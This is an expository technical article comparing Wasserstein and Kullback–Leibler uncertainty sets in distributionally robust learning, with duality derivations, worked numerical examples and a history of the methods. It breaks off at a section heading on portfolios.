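# Choosing between Wasserstein and KL uncertainty sets in distributionally robust learning

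## The learning problem and the two distances

Distributionally robust learning methods train a predictive model to perform acceptably on data that differ somewhat from its training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, while a robust learner minimises the highest expected loss over a set of probability distributions near those examples. The methods come from operations research, statistics and control theory, where they are called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Two common measures of nearness are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes from information theory, and the Wasserstein distance, which comes from the mathematics of transporting mass. The resulting sets contain very different distributions, so the choice of measure determines which changes in the data a model can withstand.

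### From average loss to worst-case loss

Take n training examples z₁, …, zₙ, each a pair of inputs X and an outcome Y, and a model with parameters θ. A loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model does on example z; in ordinary regression it is the squared error. The learner would like to minimise the expected loss under the distribution that generates the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so ordinary training substitutes the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each training example. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

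$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta, z_i)$$

The minimisation exploits the accidents of the sample along with its regularities, so the chosen model tends to look better on the training data than it later proves to be. Machine learning calls this overfitting. Other fields met the same effect under other names, among them the optimizer's curse and the optimization bias, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recount. The robust problem puts a set of distributions, 𝒰, where ERM has a single one:

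$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta, z)\right]$$

The set 𝒰 is the ambiguity set, also called the uncertainty set, and the inner maximum is the worst-case loss of the model θ. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe the problem as a game between an optimiser and an adversary. The choice of 𝒰 determines how severe the worst case is. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two extremes. If 𝒰 contains only the true distribution, the problem is ordinary optimisation under known probabilities. If 𝒰 contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the learner prepares for the worst outcome and ignores probabilities.

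The ambiguity set must be chosen before the worst case can be computed, because the worst case is a maximum over the set. Suppose a clinic has records of 100 patients, 90 of them under 65 and 10 older, and must choose between two models that predict complications. Model A has an average loss of 0.10 on the younger patients and 0.60 on the older ones, or 0.15 overall. Model B has a loss of 0.20 on both groups. ERM picks A. If the ambiguity set allows the share of older patients to rise to 30 per cent, A's worst-case loss is 0.25 while B's stays at 0.20, so the robust choice is B. Suppose instead that the set keeps the shares fixed but allows every blood-test reading to be off by two units, and that B relies heavily on this test. B's loss might then rise to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for A, and the robust choice would be A. The clinic cannot tell from the 100 records which set is right, so it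 must decide before training whether to guard against a change in its mix of patients or against errors in its blood tests.

In practice, the set is usually a ball containing all distributions whose distance from a nominal distribution P is at most some radius. P is typically the empirical distribution, but it can also be a model fitted to the data.

### Two distances, one example

For distributions over a finite list of outcomes, with probabilities qᵢ under Q and pᵢ under P, the KL divergence is

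$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i\,\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

For continuous distributions, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero only when Q and P agree. A KL ball of radius ρ contains every Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ.

Let P put probability 0.5 on the value 0 and 0.5 on the value 10, and let Q put 0.2 on 0 and 0.8 on 10. Then KL(Q‖P) = 0.2 log 0.4 + 0.8 log 1.6, which is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. This sum depends only on the probabilities, so it would be the same if 10 were replaced by 1,000 in both distributions. KL is also not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(P‖Q), is about 0.22, and a ball built on it is a different set.

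The Wasserstein distance does depend on where the outcomes lie. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with two piles of sand: a transport plan says how much sand to carry from each spot in the pile P to each spot in the pile Q, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. Formally,

$$W_p(Q,P)=\left(\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\left[d(z,z')^{p}\right]\right)^{1/p}$$

where γ ranges over the transport plans, that is, the joint distributions of z and z′ in which z follows Q and z′ follows P. The function d is the ground cost, the distance between two individual data points. A p-Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every Q with W_p(Q, P) ≤ ε.

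In the example, the optimal plan moves 0.3 of the mass from 0 to 10. With p = 1, the distance is 0.3 × 10 = 3. With p = 2, it is the square root of 0.3 × 100, about 5.5. If the second outcome were 1,000 instead of 10, the 1-Wasserstein distance would be 300.

The Wasserstein distance, unlike KL, requires a ground cost, and choosing one for real data takes judgement. The clinic would have to decide how many units of blood pressure count as much as one year of age, and whether mass may move from one outcome Y to another. An infinite cost for changing Y restricts the ball to changes in the inputs.

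### Support

If both probabilities instead stay at 0.5 and the second outcome moves from 10 to 11, the 1-Wasserstein distance from P to the new distribution is only 0.5, since half the mass moves one unit. The KL divergence is infinite because the new distribution gives probability 0.5 to the value 11 and P gives it none, so the ratio inside the logarithm divides by zero.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. KL(Q‖P) can be finite only if Q gives no probability to any event that has probability zero under P, a condition called absolute continuity. Every distribution in a KL ball around the empirical distribution of n distinct data points therefore has its support among those points, and can be written as n weights that sum to one. The most extreme choice puts all the weight on one point, at a divergence of log n, which is about 4.6 for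 the clinic's 100 patients. At that radius the ball contains every possible reweighting of the patients, so the worst-case loss equals the largest loss on any single record, and a larger radius adds nothing. No distribution in the ball gives any probability to a patient record that isn't in the data. Chen and Paschalidis warn that this constraint could harm a model's performance on new data.

The restriction depends on the centre of the ball as well as on the divergence. A KL ball around a normal distribution fitted to the data contains other continuous distributions, which give probability to outcomes that nobody has observed. Hu and Hong use nominal distributions of this general sort in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2013). In machine learning, however, the ball is usually centred on the empirical distribution of the data.

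A Wasserstein ball around the same data points also contains reweightings, since mass can move from one data point to another, though moving it farther uses more of the radius ε. It also contains distributions with mass between and beyond the data points. Spreading each point's mass evenly over an interval that extends h to either side moves the mass h/2 on average, so a 1-Wasserstein ball with ε of at least h/2 contains the resulting continuous distribution. With p = 1 and ε = 0.5, a thousandth of the mass can move 500 units if the rest stays put. With p = 2 and the same ε, it can move about 16 units. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts p = 1 with the limiting case p = ∞, in which no mass may move farther than ε.

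The extra distributions in the ball may not be an asset. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that a Wasserstein set can include many distributions that are inconsistent with the nominal one, and that guarding against them gives a model poor average performance. This objection is strong for structured data such as images, because a point halfway between two photographs is rarely a photograph. It is weaker for data such as blood pressure readings, where a value between two recorded values is ordinary.

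### Close relatives of KL

KL belongs to a larger family, the φ-divergences. Each takes the ratio of the two probabilities at every outcome, applies a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, and averages the result under P:

$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\phi\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]$$

Setting φ(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and setting φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. In the example with outcomes 0 and 10, the ratios are 0.4 and 1.6, so the chi-square divergence is 0.36.

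Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, is also a worst-case expected loss. At level α, it is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. This equals the highest expected loss over all distributions Q that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. With α = 0.1 and 100 patients, the worst such Q spreads all its weight evenly over the ten patients with the highest losses.

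Some experiments use chi-square or CVaR sets in place of KL. The substitution makes no difference to the support, because all three sets contain only reweightings of the data. CVaR caps each weight, whereas KL and chi-square limit an average over all the weights and can let a single point gain a great deal. *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2025) uses a similar contrast to conclude that a ball that caps the probability ratios suits a decision-maker who cares about the worst costs, while a ball built on weighted squared differences suits one who cares about overall performance, because that ball's size trades average cost against variability.

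Not every φ-divergence confines Q to the data. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the confinement to φ growing faster than linearly, as it does for KL and chi-square. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, has a φ that grows only linearly. A total variation ball can therefore contain distributions that place some mass on unseen outcomes, although most authors who use one add a condition that rules this out.

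### Two purposes of a ball

One reason to train against a ball is sampling error, the gap between the empirical distribution and the distribution that generated the data. *A General Wasserstein Framework* presents the robust problem as a way to address this gap, and *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the true distribution lies in the ambiguity set. If it does, any model's true expected loss is at most its worst-case loss over the set, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low true expected loss.

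Because KL divergence depends on the distributions' supports, a continuous true distribution lies outside every KL ball around the empirical distribution, however large ρ is. An argument that relies on the ball containing the true distribution can therefore work for Wasserstein balls but not for these KL balls. Guarantees for these KL balls must bound the expected loss another way.

The other reason is distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that generated the training data and the one that generates the data the model is later used on. In this case, the ball should contain the distributions that may arise in use. *Generative Ambiguity Modeling* defines the ambiguity set this way, as a set of possible test distributions.

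In the clinic example, protecting against sampling error and protecting against a change in the patient population require very different radii. If 10 per cent of patients are over 65, their share in a random sample of 100 has a standard error of three percentage points. Reweighting the records from 10 to 13 per cent gives a KL divergence of about 0.005. With 10,000 records, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the corresponding divergence to about 0.00005. If the clinic then opens a branch in a retirement town where 30 per cent of patients are over 65, the new mix has a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the old one, and more records from the old site won't reduce it. A radius that shrinks as data accumulate is sensible against sampling error, because the robust problem then approaches the ordinary one under the true distribution. But as the clinic gathered more data, the same shrinking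 radius would remove protection against the shift to the retirement town.

A ball of fixed radius specifies the size of a shift but leaves its direction open. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with robust satisficing, a method that fixes an acceptable loss in advance and then limits how fast the loss can exceed it as the distribution moves away from the nominal one. The error bounds favour DRO when the learner knows the magnitude of the shift but not its direction, since the radius can encode the magnitude. Robust satisficing can do better when the learner knows the direction and has only a vague idea of the magnitude. Simulations largely agreed with the bounds.

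### First uses

The worst-case approach predates both Wasserstein and KL balls. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), Herbert Scarf looked for the order quantity that maximises a seller's worst-case expected profit when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Rahimian and Mehrotra call Scarf arguably the first to take this approach, and they credit its current name to Delage and Ye (2010). Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined only by these, like Scarf's, stays large however much data there is. This weakness led researchers to use balls, which can shrink as the amount of data grows.

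KL balls come partly from economics. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, by Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), studies a decision-maker who distrusts a model of the economy and guards against every alternative within a given relative entropy of that model. Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence. The 2004 draft describes a "malevolent second agent" who selects the alternative. It also shows that, in continuous time, absolute continuity lets this agent change the drift of a random process but not its volatility. In operations research, El Ghaoui and colleagues used KL balls around normal distributions in 2003, and Calafiore used them around discrete ones in 2007. Hu and Hong extended the method in 2013 to general distributions, continuous or discrete, bounded or unbounded.

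Pflug and Wozabal introduced Wasserstein balls as uncertainty sets in a finance paper, *Ambiguity in portfolio selection* (2007), which treated the case of finitely many outcomes. Wozabal's *A Framework for Optimization under Ambiguity* (2008) proposed finite-dimensional versions of the general problem, but these were non-convex and so hard to solve at scale. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) removed this difficulty by showing that, under mild assumptions, the problem is equivalent to a finite convex program, and in many cases to a linear one.

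## How each ball builds its worst case

The worst-case loss is a maximum over a set of distributions that would be slow or impossible to search directly. For both balls, this maximum equals a minimum over a single number. The argument uses Lagrangian duality, a standard technique for constrained problems. It replaces the limit on distance with a penalty for each unit of distance, then finds the penalty at which the worst distribution's distance equals the radius. The calculation also shows what the worst distribution looks like.

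The example for both balls is a data set of five training examples with outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, each with weight 20 per cent. A fixed model's loss on each example equals the outcome, so the mean loss is 4 and the variance is 10. The model stays fixed inside the maximum, so ℓ(z) is short for ℓ(θ, z) below.

### The KL ball: exponential tilting

Hu and Hong change the unknown from the distribution Q to the ratio L(z) of its probabilities to those of P. The expected loss under Q is then an average under P with weights L, and the KL divergence is the average of L log L:

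$$\max_{L\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_P[L\,\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[L\log L]\le\rho,\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[L]=1$$

The objective is linear in L and the constraint is convex, which makes this an easy problem of its kind. With a price λ on the divergence, the adversary maximises E[Lℓ − λL log L] and must still keep the average of L at one. At the best L, moving a little weight from one example to another can't help. The derivative ℓ(z) − λ(log L(z) + 1) must therefore take the same value at every z, so log L(z) equals ℓ(z)/λ plus a constant, and

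$$L^*(z)=\frac{e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]}$$

Each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss. This is exponential tilting. Putting L* back into the objective gives λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], and adding the price of the permitted divergence, λρ, gives the dual:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\ \left\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]\right\}$$

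Every λ on the right gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and Hu and Hong prove that the best bound is exact.

In the example with ρ = 0.1, the minimum is at λ ≈ 7.94, so each extra unit of loss multiplies an outcome's weight by exp(1/7.94), or about 1.13. The weights are 12.5, 14.2, 16.1, 18.3 and 38.9 per cent, and the worst-case mean is 5.51. This reweighting nearly doubles the weight of the largest outcome and leaves the smallest with more than half of its original weight.

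A larger radius lowers λ and steepens the tilt. Hu and Hong show that λ reaches zero and all the weight falls on the largest loss once ρ is at least log(1/κ), where κ is the probability of that loss under P. Without ties, this threshold is the radius log n from earlier, about 1.61 here. If two of the five examples tied for the largest loss, the threshold would fall to log 2.5, about 0.92.

The formula requires E[exp(ℓ/λ)] to be finite for some λ. This holds for every empirical distribution but can fail when the ball is centred on a fitted distribution with a heavy tail. A fitted centre also changes the form of the worst case. When P is a multivariate normal distribution and the loss is linear in the data, Hu and Hong find that tilting shifts the mean but keeps the distribution normal with the same covariance, so it can look like moving the data.

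The dual depends on the data points only through their losses. Two patients with the same loss therefore receive the same weight ratio, even if their records are very different or a small change to either record would have sharply increased the loss.

### The Wasserstein ball: points that move

The Wasserstein calculation also starts with a price, written γ from here on (in the definition of the distance, γ stood for a transport plan). The adversary now chooses Q to maximise its expected loss minus γ times the transport cost. Choosing Q and the cheapest plan together amounts to deciding, for each nominal point z, where its mass should go. With the limit on total cost gone, nothing links these decisions any more, and each point can go to its own best destination z′:

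$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \left\{\gamma\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[\sup_{z'}\left(\ell(z')-\gamma\,d(z,z')^p\right)\right]\right\}$$

The supremum, or least upper bound, replaces the maximum because sometimes no distribution attains it. A point keeps moving as long as moving further raises its loss by more than it raises the penalty for distance. The penalty per unit of distance, γ, is the same for all points, and minimising over γ sets it so that their combined movement fits the radius.

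The equality holds for any positive radius if the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved it for p = 1 and an empirical centre. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, extended it to every p ≥ 1 and every nominal distribution. They build near-worst distributions explicitly from the optimality conditions for γ. Kuhn and colleagues give a shorter proof based on the step of maximizing separately for each point.

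In the five-number example with p = 1, moving a point up by one unit raises its loss by one unit. If γ is below 1, this increase exceeds the transport penalty however far the point moves, so the inner supremum is infinite. If γ is 1 or more, moving a point never raises its loss by more than the penalty. The minimum is therefore at γ = 1, and the worst-case loss is 4 + ε. A radius of ε = 1.51 gives 5.51, the same as the KL ball with ρ = 0.1.

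When the penalty is exactly 1 per unit of transport distance, every upward move adds as much to the expected loss as to the penalty, so many distributions reach 5.51. All five points could shift up by 1.51. Alternatively, 15.1 per cent of the mass could move from 10 to 20, or 0.15 per cent from 10 to 1,000. The second of these appears in the table beside the KL worst case.

| Outcome | Training data (%) | KL ball, ρ = 0.1 (%) | 1-Wasserstein ball, ε = 1.51 (%) |
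|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 14.2 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 16.1 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 38.9 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 15.1 |
| Mean | 4 | 5.51 | 5.51 |

For this loss, the two balls give the same worst-case mean, but their worst cases differ once the loss depends on values beyond the data. Suppose the loss is 1 when the outcome reaches 12 and 0 otherwise. Every distribution in the KL ball has a loss of zero, whatever the radius. In the 1-Wasserstein ball with ε = 1.51, the adversary first moves all of the mass at 10, the point nearest the threshold, up to 12. This uses 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of the radius. The next nearest point is 4, which is 8 units away, and the remaining 1.11 is enough to move 13.9 per cent of the total mass from there. The worst-case probability of reaching 12 is therefore about 34 per cent.

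Part of the mass at 4 has moved, and the rest has stayed there. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists for n training points, then there is one with at most n + 1 points in which no more than one training point's mass is split this way.

A Wasserstein ball need not contain a worst-case distribution. In one of Gao and Kleywegt's examples, all the nominal mass sits at 0, and the loss is zero up to a threshold a, then rises by one per unit of distance. With p = 1 and radius ε, moving a share s of the mass to distance ε/s uses the whole radius and gives an expected loss of ε − sa. Moving a smaller share farther always increases this loss, so it approaches ε without reaching it as the share shrinks toward zero and the distance grows without limit.

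Setting p = 2 removes this degeneracy in the five-number example. The cost now grows with the square of the distance, so each point moves until the marginal cost 2γ(z′ − z) equals the marginal gain of 1. All five points move up by 1.51, the worst case is unique, and its mean is again 5.51. The ball still contains distributions with some mass at 20, but at most 2.3 per cent of the mass can move there from 10, which would raise the mean by only 0.23.

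### How fast the loss may grow

Now let the loss be the square of the outcome, as it might be in a regression problem. Its mean over the five points is 26. With p = 1, the adversary can move a share ε/D of the mass from 10 to a point D units higher. The new distribution is at Wasserstein distance ε from the original however large D is, but the mean loss rises by (ε/D)(D² + 20D) = ε(D + 20), which grows without limit as D increases. The worst-case loss is therefore infinite for every positive radius, so the robust problem can't be used to choose between models.

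Gao and Kleywegt's general condition uses the rise in the loss between a fixed point and a distant one, divided by the distance to the power p. If this ratio has no upper bound as the distance grows, the worst-case loss is infinite for every ε > 0. They conclude that p should be at least as large as the smallest order for which the ratio stays bounded. For data without natural limits, absolute error can use p = 1, but squared error needs p of at least 2.

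A bounded range of outcomes also makes the worst case finite, but then the assumed bound can largely determine the result. In the squared-loss example with p = 1 and ε = 1.51, the worst-case loss is about 192 with an upper limit of 100 on the outcome, and about 1,551 with a limit of 1,000. For a KL ball of any radius around the same data, the worst-case loss can't exceed 100, the largest loss in the sample.

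With p = 2, the worst-case squared loss is finite. The dual reaches its minimum at a multiplier slightly above 4, and the worst case scales every outcome by about 1.30. The point at 10 moves almost three units and the point at 1 moves only 0.3, because a given step raises the squared loss more at larger values. The worst-case loss is (√26 + 1.51)², or about 43.7.

### Small radii: variance and slope

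When the radius is small, each worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus a penalty. The difference between the balls is easier to see in these penalties than in the duals.

For the KL ball, write the weight of example i as (1 + δᵢ)/n. For small δᵢ the divergence is roughly half the average of δᵢ². The adversary wants the δᵢ to line up with the losses and must keep their average at zero, so the best choice makes δᵢ proportional to the gap between the loss of example i and the mean loss. This gives

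$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$$

In the example, the penalty is √(2 × 0.1 × 10) = 1.41, so the approximate worst-case mean is 5.41, compared with the exact 5.51. The approximation is too low because linear weights put only 37.0 per cent on the outcome 10, while exponential weights put 38.9 per cent. At ρ = 0.01 the gap shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.01. Kuhn and colleagues prove the expansion for φ-divergences in general when the loss is bounded, with a constant that depends on the curvature of φ at 1. They add that the boundedness condition can be relaxed for divergences like KL, whose φ grows faster than linearly. For a linear loss and a normal nominal distribution, the KL formula is exact at every radius.

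For a Wasserstein ball with p > 1, suppose that example i moves a short distance δᵢ in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The gain is about gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. (Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters θ.) The average of δᵢᵖ may not exceed εᵖ. Hölder's inequality then gives the largest possible average gain, and

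$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\varepsilon\left(\mathbb{E}_P\left[\|\nabla_z\ell\|_*^{\,q}\right]\right)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The star marks the dual norm, which is Euclidean length if the ground cost is Euclidean distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) derives a lower bound by considering only distributions in which each of the n points moves as a whole. Kuhn and colleagues prove the matching upper bound, assuming the growth condition above, a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, and finite averages of certain powers of the gradient. An empirical distribution always satisfies the last condition.

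The order p controls how the movement spreads over the examples. With p = 2, each point moves in proportion to its own slope, and the penalty is ε times the root-mean-square slope. With p = ∞, every point moves the full distance ε, and the penalty is ε times the mean slope. The exact robust problem for p = ∞ is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered, within a fixed limit, to maximize its loss.

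The expansion does not cover p = 1, where the penalty is ε times the largest slope of the loss (its Lipschitz constant). Kuhn and colleagues show that the average loss plus this penalty is an upper bound on the worst-case loss at every radius, and that the bound is exact if the loss is convex in the data and the data can take any value. The largest slope may occur far from every training example, so a loss with only small slopes near the data can have a large penalty for p = 1 and almost none for p = 2. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) calls the slope term the variation of the loss and describes the robust solution as a compromise between low average loss and low variation.

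The next table applies these rules to the squared loss, again with ε = 1.51 and an average loss of 26.

| Order | Slope in the penalty | Movement of the points | Approximate worst-case loss | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Largest anywhere | A sliver of mass, ever farther | – | Infinite |
| p = 2 | Root mean square over the data | In proportion to each slope | 41.4 | 43.7 |
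| p = ∞ | Mean over the data | All by 1.51 | 38.1 | 40.4 |

The clinic's two models from the earlier example differ in both quantities. If losses are constant within each age group, their standard deviation is 0.15 for Model A and zero for Model B. The slope of the loss with respect to the blood test result is about 0.01 per unit for Model A and 0.075 for Model B. A KL ball therefore penalizes Model A more, and a Wasserstein ball that allows changes in the blood test result penalizes Model B more. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the slope, and for p > 1 the penalty from a small Wasserstein ball depends on differences between patients' losses only to the extent that they come with steep slopes.

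For convex models, the robust problem can be easier to solve than the penalised problem that approximates it. A worst-case expectation is a maximum of ordinary expectations, so it stays convex in θ whenever the loss is. Kuhn and colleagues point out that variance and gradient penalties, by contrast, can make a convex training problem non-convex, and that minimising a mean plus a variance is NP-hard even for some simple convex losses.

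### The cost of computing each worst case

The KL dual adds very little computation. Hu and Hong minimise over λ and the model parameters together, so a convex problem in d parameters becomes a convex problem in d + 1. For a fixed λ, each training step computes the losses, turns them into weights with a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) and averages the usual gradients with those weights. The weights depend only on the losses, so the procedure is the same for any model or type of data.

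Many implementations fix λ in advance as a temperature and never specify ρ, so the implied radius changes during training. In the five-number example, λ = 7.94 corresponds to ρ = 0.1. If training halves every loss and λ stays the same, the implied radius falls to about 0.023. Small batches also cause error, because a softmax compares only the examples within its batch. In a batch of one, the single example gets a weight of one, and the method reduces to ordinary training.

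For Wasserstein balls, how hard the worst case is to compute depends on the inner search over z′. Some cases need no search. If the loss is linear in the data, its slope is the same everywhere and the worst case is the average loss plus ε times a norm of the coefficients. Gao and Kleywegt obtain this result as a special case. If outcomes come from a finite list, Gao and Kleywegt replace the inner supremum with one linear constraint for each pair of outcomes. The convex program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn covers losses that are a maximum of finitely many concave pieces. For other losses, Gao and Kleywegt make K copies of each training point and move each copy separately. Under a growth condition, the error falls in proportion to 1/(nK).

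The loss of a neural network is neither convex nor concave in its inputs, so the search for z′ can stop at a local maximum and underestimate the worst case. The upper bound from the Lipschitz constant can also be hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues note that finding this constant is NP-hard even for some convex quadratic losses. When p = 2 and the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most M, a penalty γ above M/2 makes the squared distance outweigh the curvature of the loss, so the objective has only one local maximum. But a high penalty generally means a small radius.

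Practitioners therefore approximate the search in one of two ways. Some take a few gradient ascent steps on each input, as in an adversarial attack, and each step requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network. Others add the gradient penalty from the small-radius expansion, which requires computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and then differentiating that gradient with respect to the parameters.

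*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) implements both balls for language models. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which a rater preferred. According to the paper, the usual method for min-max problems, alternating gradient steps, does not fit here because the adversary's distribution has no parameters to adjust and the only available data come from the nominal distribution. The KL version uses a softmax over the losses at a fixed temperature. The Wasserstein version adds a multiple of the root-mean-square gradient as a penalty. This relies on an earlier result that, for p = 2 and a radius of order 1/√n, the penalised loss differs from the exact robust loss by a term of order 1/n. For text, the gradient requires a continuous representation of the words, so the choice of representation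 becomes part of the ground cost.

Xu and colleagues trained models of one and three billion parameters with both versions, but reported only the KL version for an eight-billion-parameter model, citing limited computing resources. The order-1/n result also gives no guarantee at a fixed, larger radius, which a learner might choose to protect against distribution shift. In the squared-loss example with ε = 1.51, the worst-case loss exceeds the average by 17.7 units, and the penalty for p = 2 falls 2.3 units short of that gap.

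## The case for Wasserstein balls

Advocates of Wasserstein balls argue that an ambiguity set should be able to contain the distribution that generated the data, and that it should distinguish a small error in a data point from a large one. A KL ball around a finite sample of continuous data can do neither.

### Covering the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn want an upper limit on the expected loss that a trained model will have on new data. Let θ̂ be the model that minimises the worst-case loss, and let Ĵ be that minimum, which they call a certificate. They look for a method that satisfies

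$$\Pr\left\{\mathbb{E}_{P^{*}}[\ell(\hat\theta,z)]\le \hat J\right\}\ \ge\ 1-\beta$$

where P* is the true distribution, β is a small number such as 0.05, and the probability refers to the random draw of the training data. The inequality follows at once if the ball contains P* with probability 1 − β, even though the learner chose θ̂ for its results on the same sample.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtain a suitable radius from results on how quickly the empirical distribution approaches P* in Wasserstein distance. If P* is continuous, no such radius exists for a KL ball around the same empirical distribution.

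A KL ball can lead to a useless decision, as an example from Gao and Kleywegt shows. An operator earns one unit for each customer who arrives while a system is on, pays for the time it runs, and has records of past arrival times. ERM switches the system on only at the exact instants when someone arrived in the records. This costs nothing and catches every recorded customer, but it misses a customer who comes a second later. The same schedule is optimal for every KL ball, because reweighting the records doesn't change the arrival times in them. A Wasserstein ball includes arrivals slightly earlier or later than the recorded ones. In a small simulation with ten records, the Wasserstein schedule came close to the best schedule under the true arrival process.

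The coverage argument also applies to distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Kido, 2022) considers a state government deciding whom to admit to an employment programme, using a randomised trial from another state. Earnings in the new state may take values that never occurred in the trial, so Kido allows for changes in outcomes with a 1-Wasserstein ball of fixed radius. Kido still assumes that every type of person in the new state, as described by inputs such as age and previous earnings, also appears in the old one. In an application to welfare-to-work experiments from the early 1980s, the robust rule did better in the target population than a rule that assumed similar people would respond alike in both places.

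### Near misses and far ones

Suppose a blood test reads 100 for 98 per cent of patients, 101 for 1 per cent and 200 for 1 per cent. If half of all patients move from 100 to 101, the new distribution has a KL divergence of about 1.66 from the old one. If they move from 100 to 200 instead, the divergence is the same, but the 1-Wasserstein distance rises from 0.5 to 50. If a clinic uses a KL ball large enough to protect against the one-unit calibration error, it must also prepare for the 100-unit jump.

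Gao and Kleywegt find the same effect in photographs, which they reduce to histograms over 256 grey levels. A device that loses contrast has made the observed image paler than the true one, so the observed histogram is the true histogram squeezed inwards. They compare the observed image with the true image and with a third image that is too dark to show much detail.

| Image compared with the observed one | KL divergence | 1-Wasserstein distance, in grey levels |
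|---|---|---|
| True image | 5.05 | 30.7 |
| Dark image | 2.33 | 84.0 |

A KL ball with a radius between 2.33 and 5.05 contains the dark image but not the true one, and any larger KL ball contains both. A 1-Wasserstein ball with a radius between 30.7 and 84.0 contains only the true image.

This result depends on the kind of error Gao and Kleywegt chose. Lost contrast moves pixels by a limited number of grey levels, which is what transport cost measures. If the dark image had been the true one, the KL ball would have been the better choice. The KL figures also depend on the number of bins, since merging neighbouring grey levels can lower a KL divergence but never raise it.

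### The newsvendor's worst case

Gao and Kleywegt also compared worst-case distributions in a standard inventory problem, in which a newsvendor orders stock before knowing demand. Each unsold copy and each missed sale costs one unit. They drew either 50 or 500 past demands from a binomial distribution (100 trials with probability 0.5) or a geometric distribution with parameter 0.1, and limited demand to the range from 0 to 100. To make the comparison fair, they chose each radius so that the ball contained the true distribution with probability above 95 per cent.

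A KL ball could not have met this condition, because 50 draws leave many of the 101 possible values unobserved. The rival ball used reverse KL, which allows some mass on unseen outcomes, no matter how far they are from the observed ones.

With binomial demand, the Wasserstein worst case had one hump at low demand and one at high demand, with smooth tails. The reverse-KL worst case had a large spike at 100 copies, the maximum allowed, although this demand rarely exceeds 70. The spike was larger with 50 observations than with 500. With geometric demand, the reverse-KL worst case also had spikes at the limit, while the Wasserstein worst case had a heavy but smooth tail. Gao and Kleywegt point out that the upper limit on demand is often arbitrary, so a worst case that depends on it is arbitrary too.

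Gao and Kleywegt's study is weak evidence against KL balls. An ordinary KL ball can't produce a spike at an unobserved value, so the spike comes from reverse KL. They also judged the worst-case distributions by their shape and did not report what the resulting orders would have cost.

A remark by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gives another reason to doubt the vendor's gains. If demand can take any value and p = 1, the penalty depends on the order only through the steepest slope of the cost, which is 1 for every order. The same order therefore minimises both the average and the worst-case cost, and the radius changes only the predicted cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this could explain why ERM does surprisingly well in such problems.

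### Portfolios and the effect of the radius

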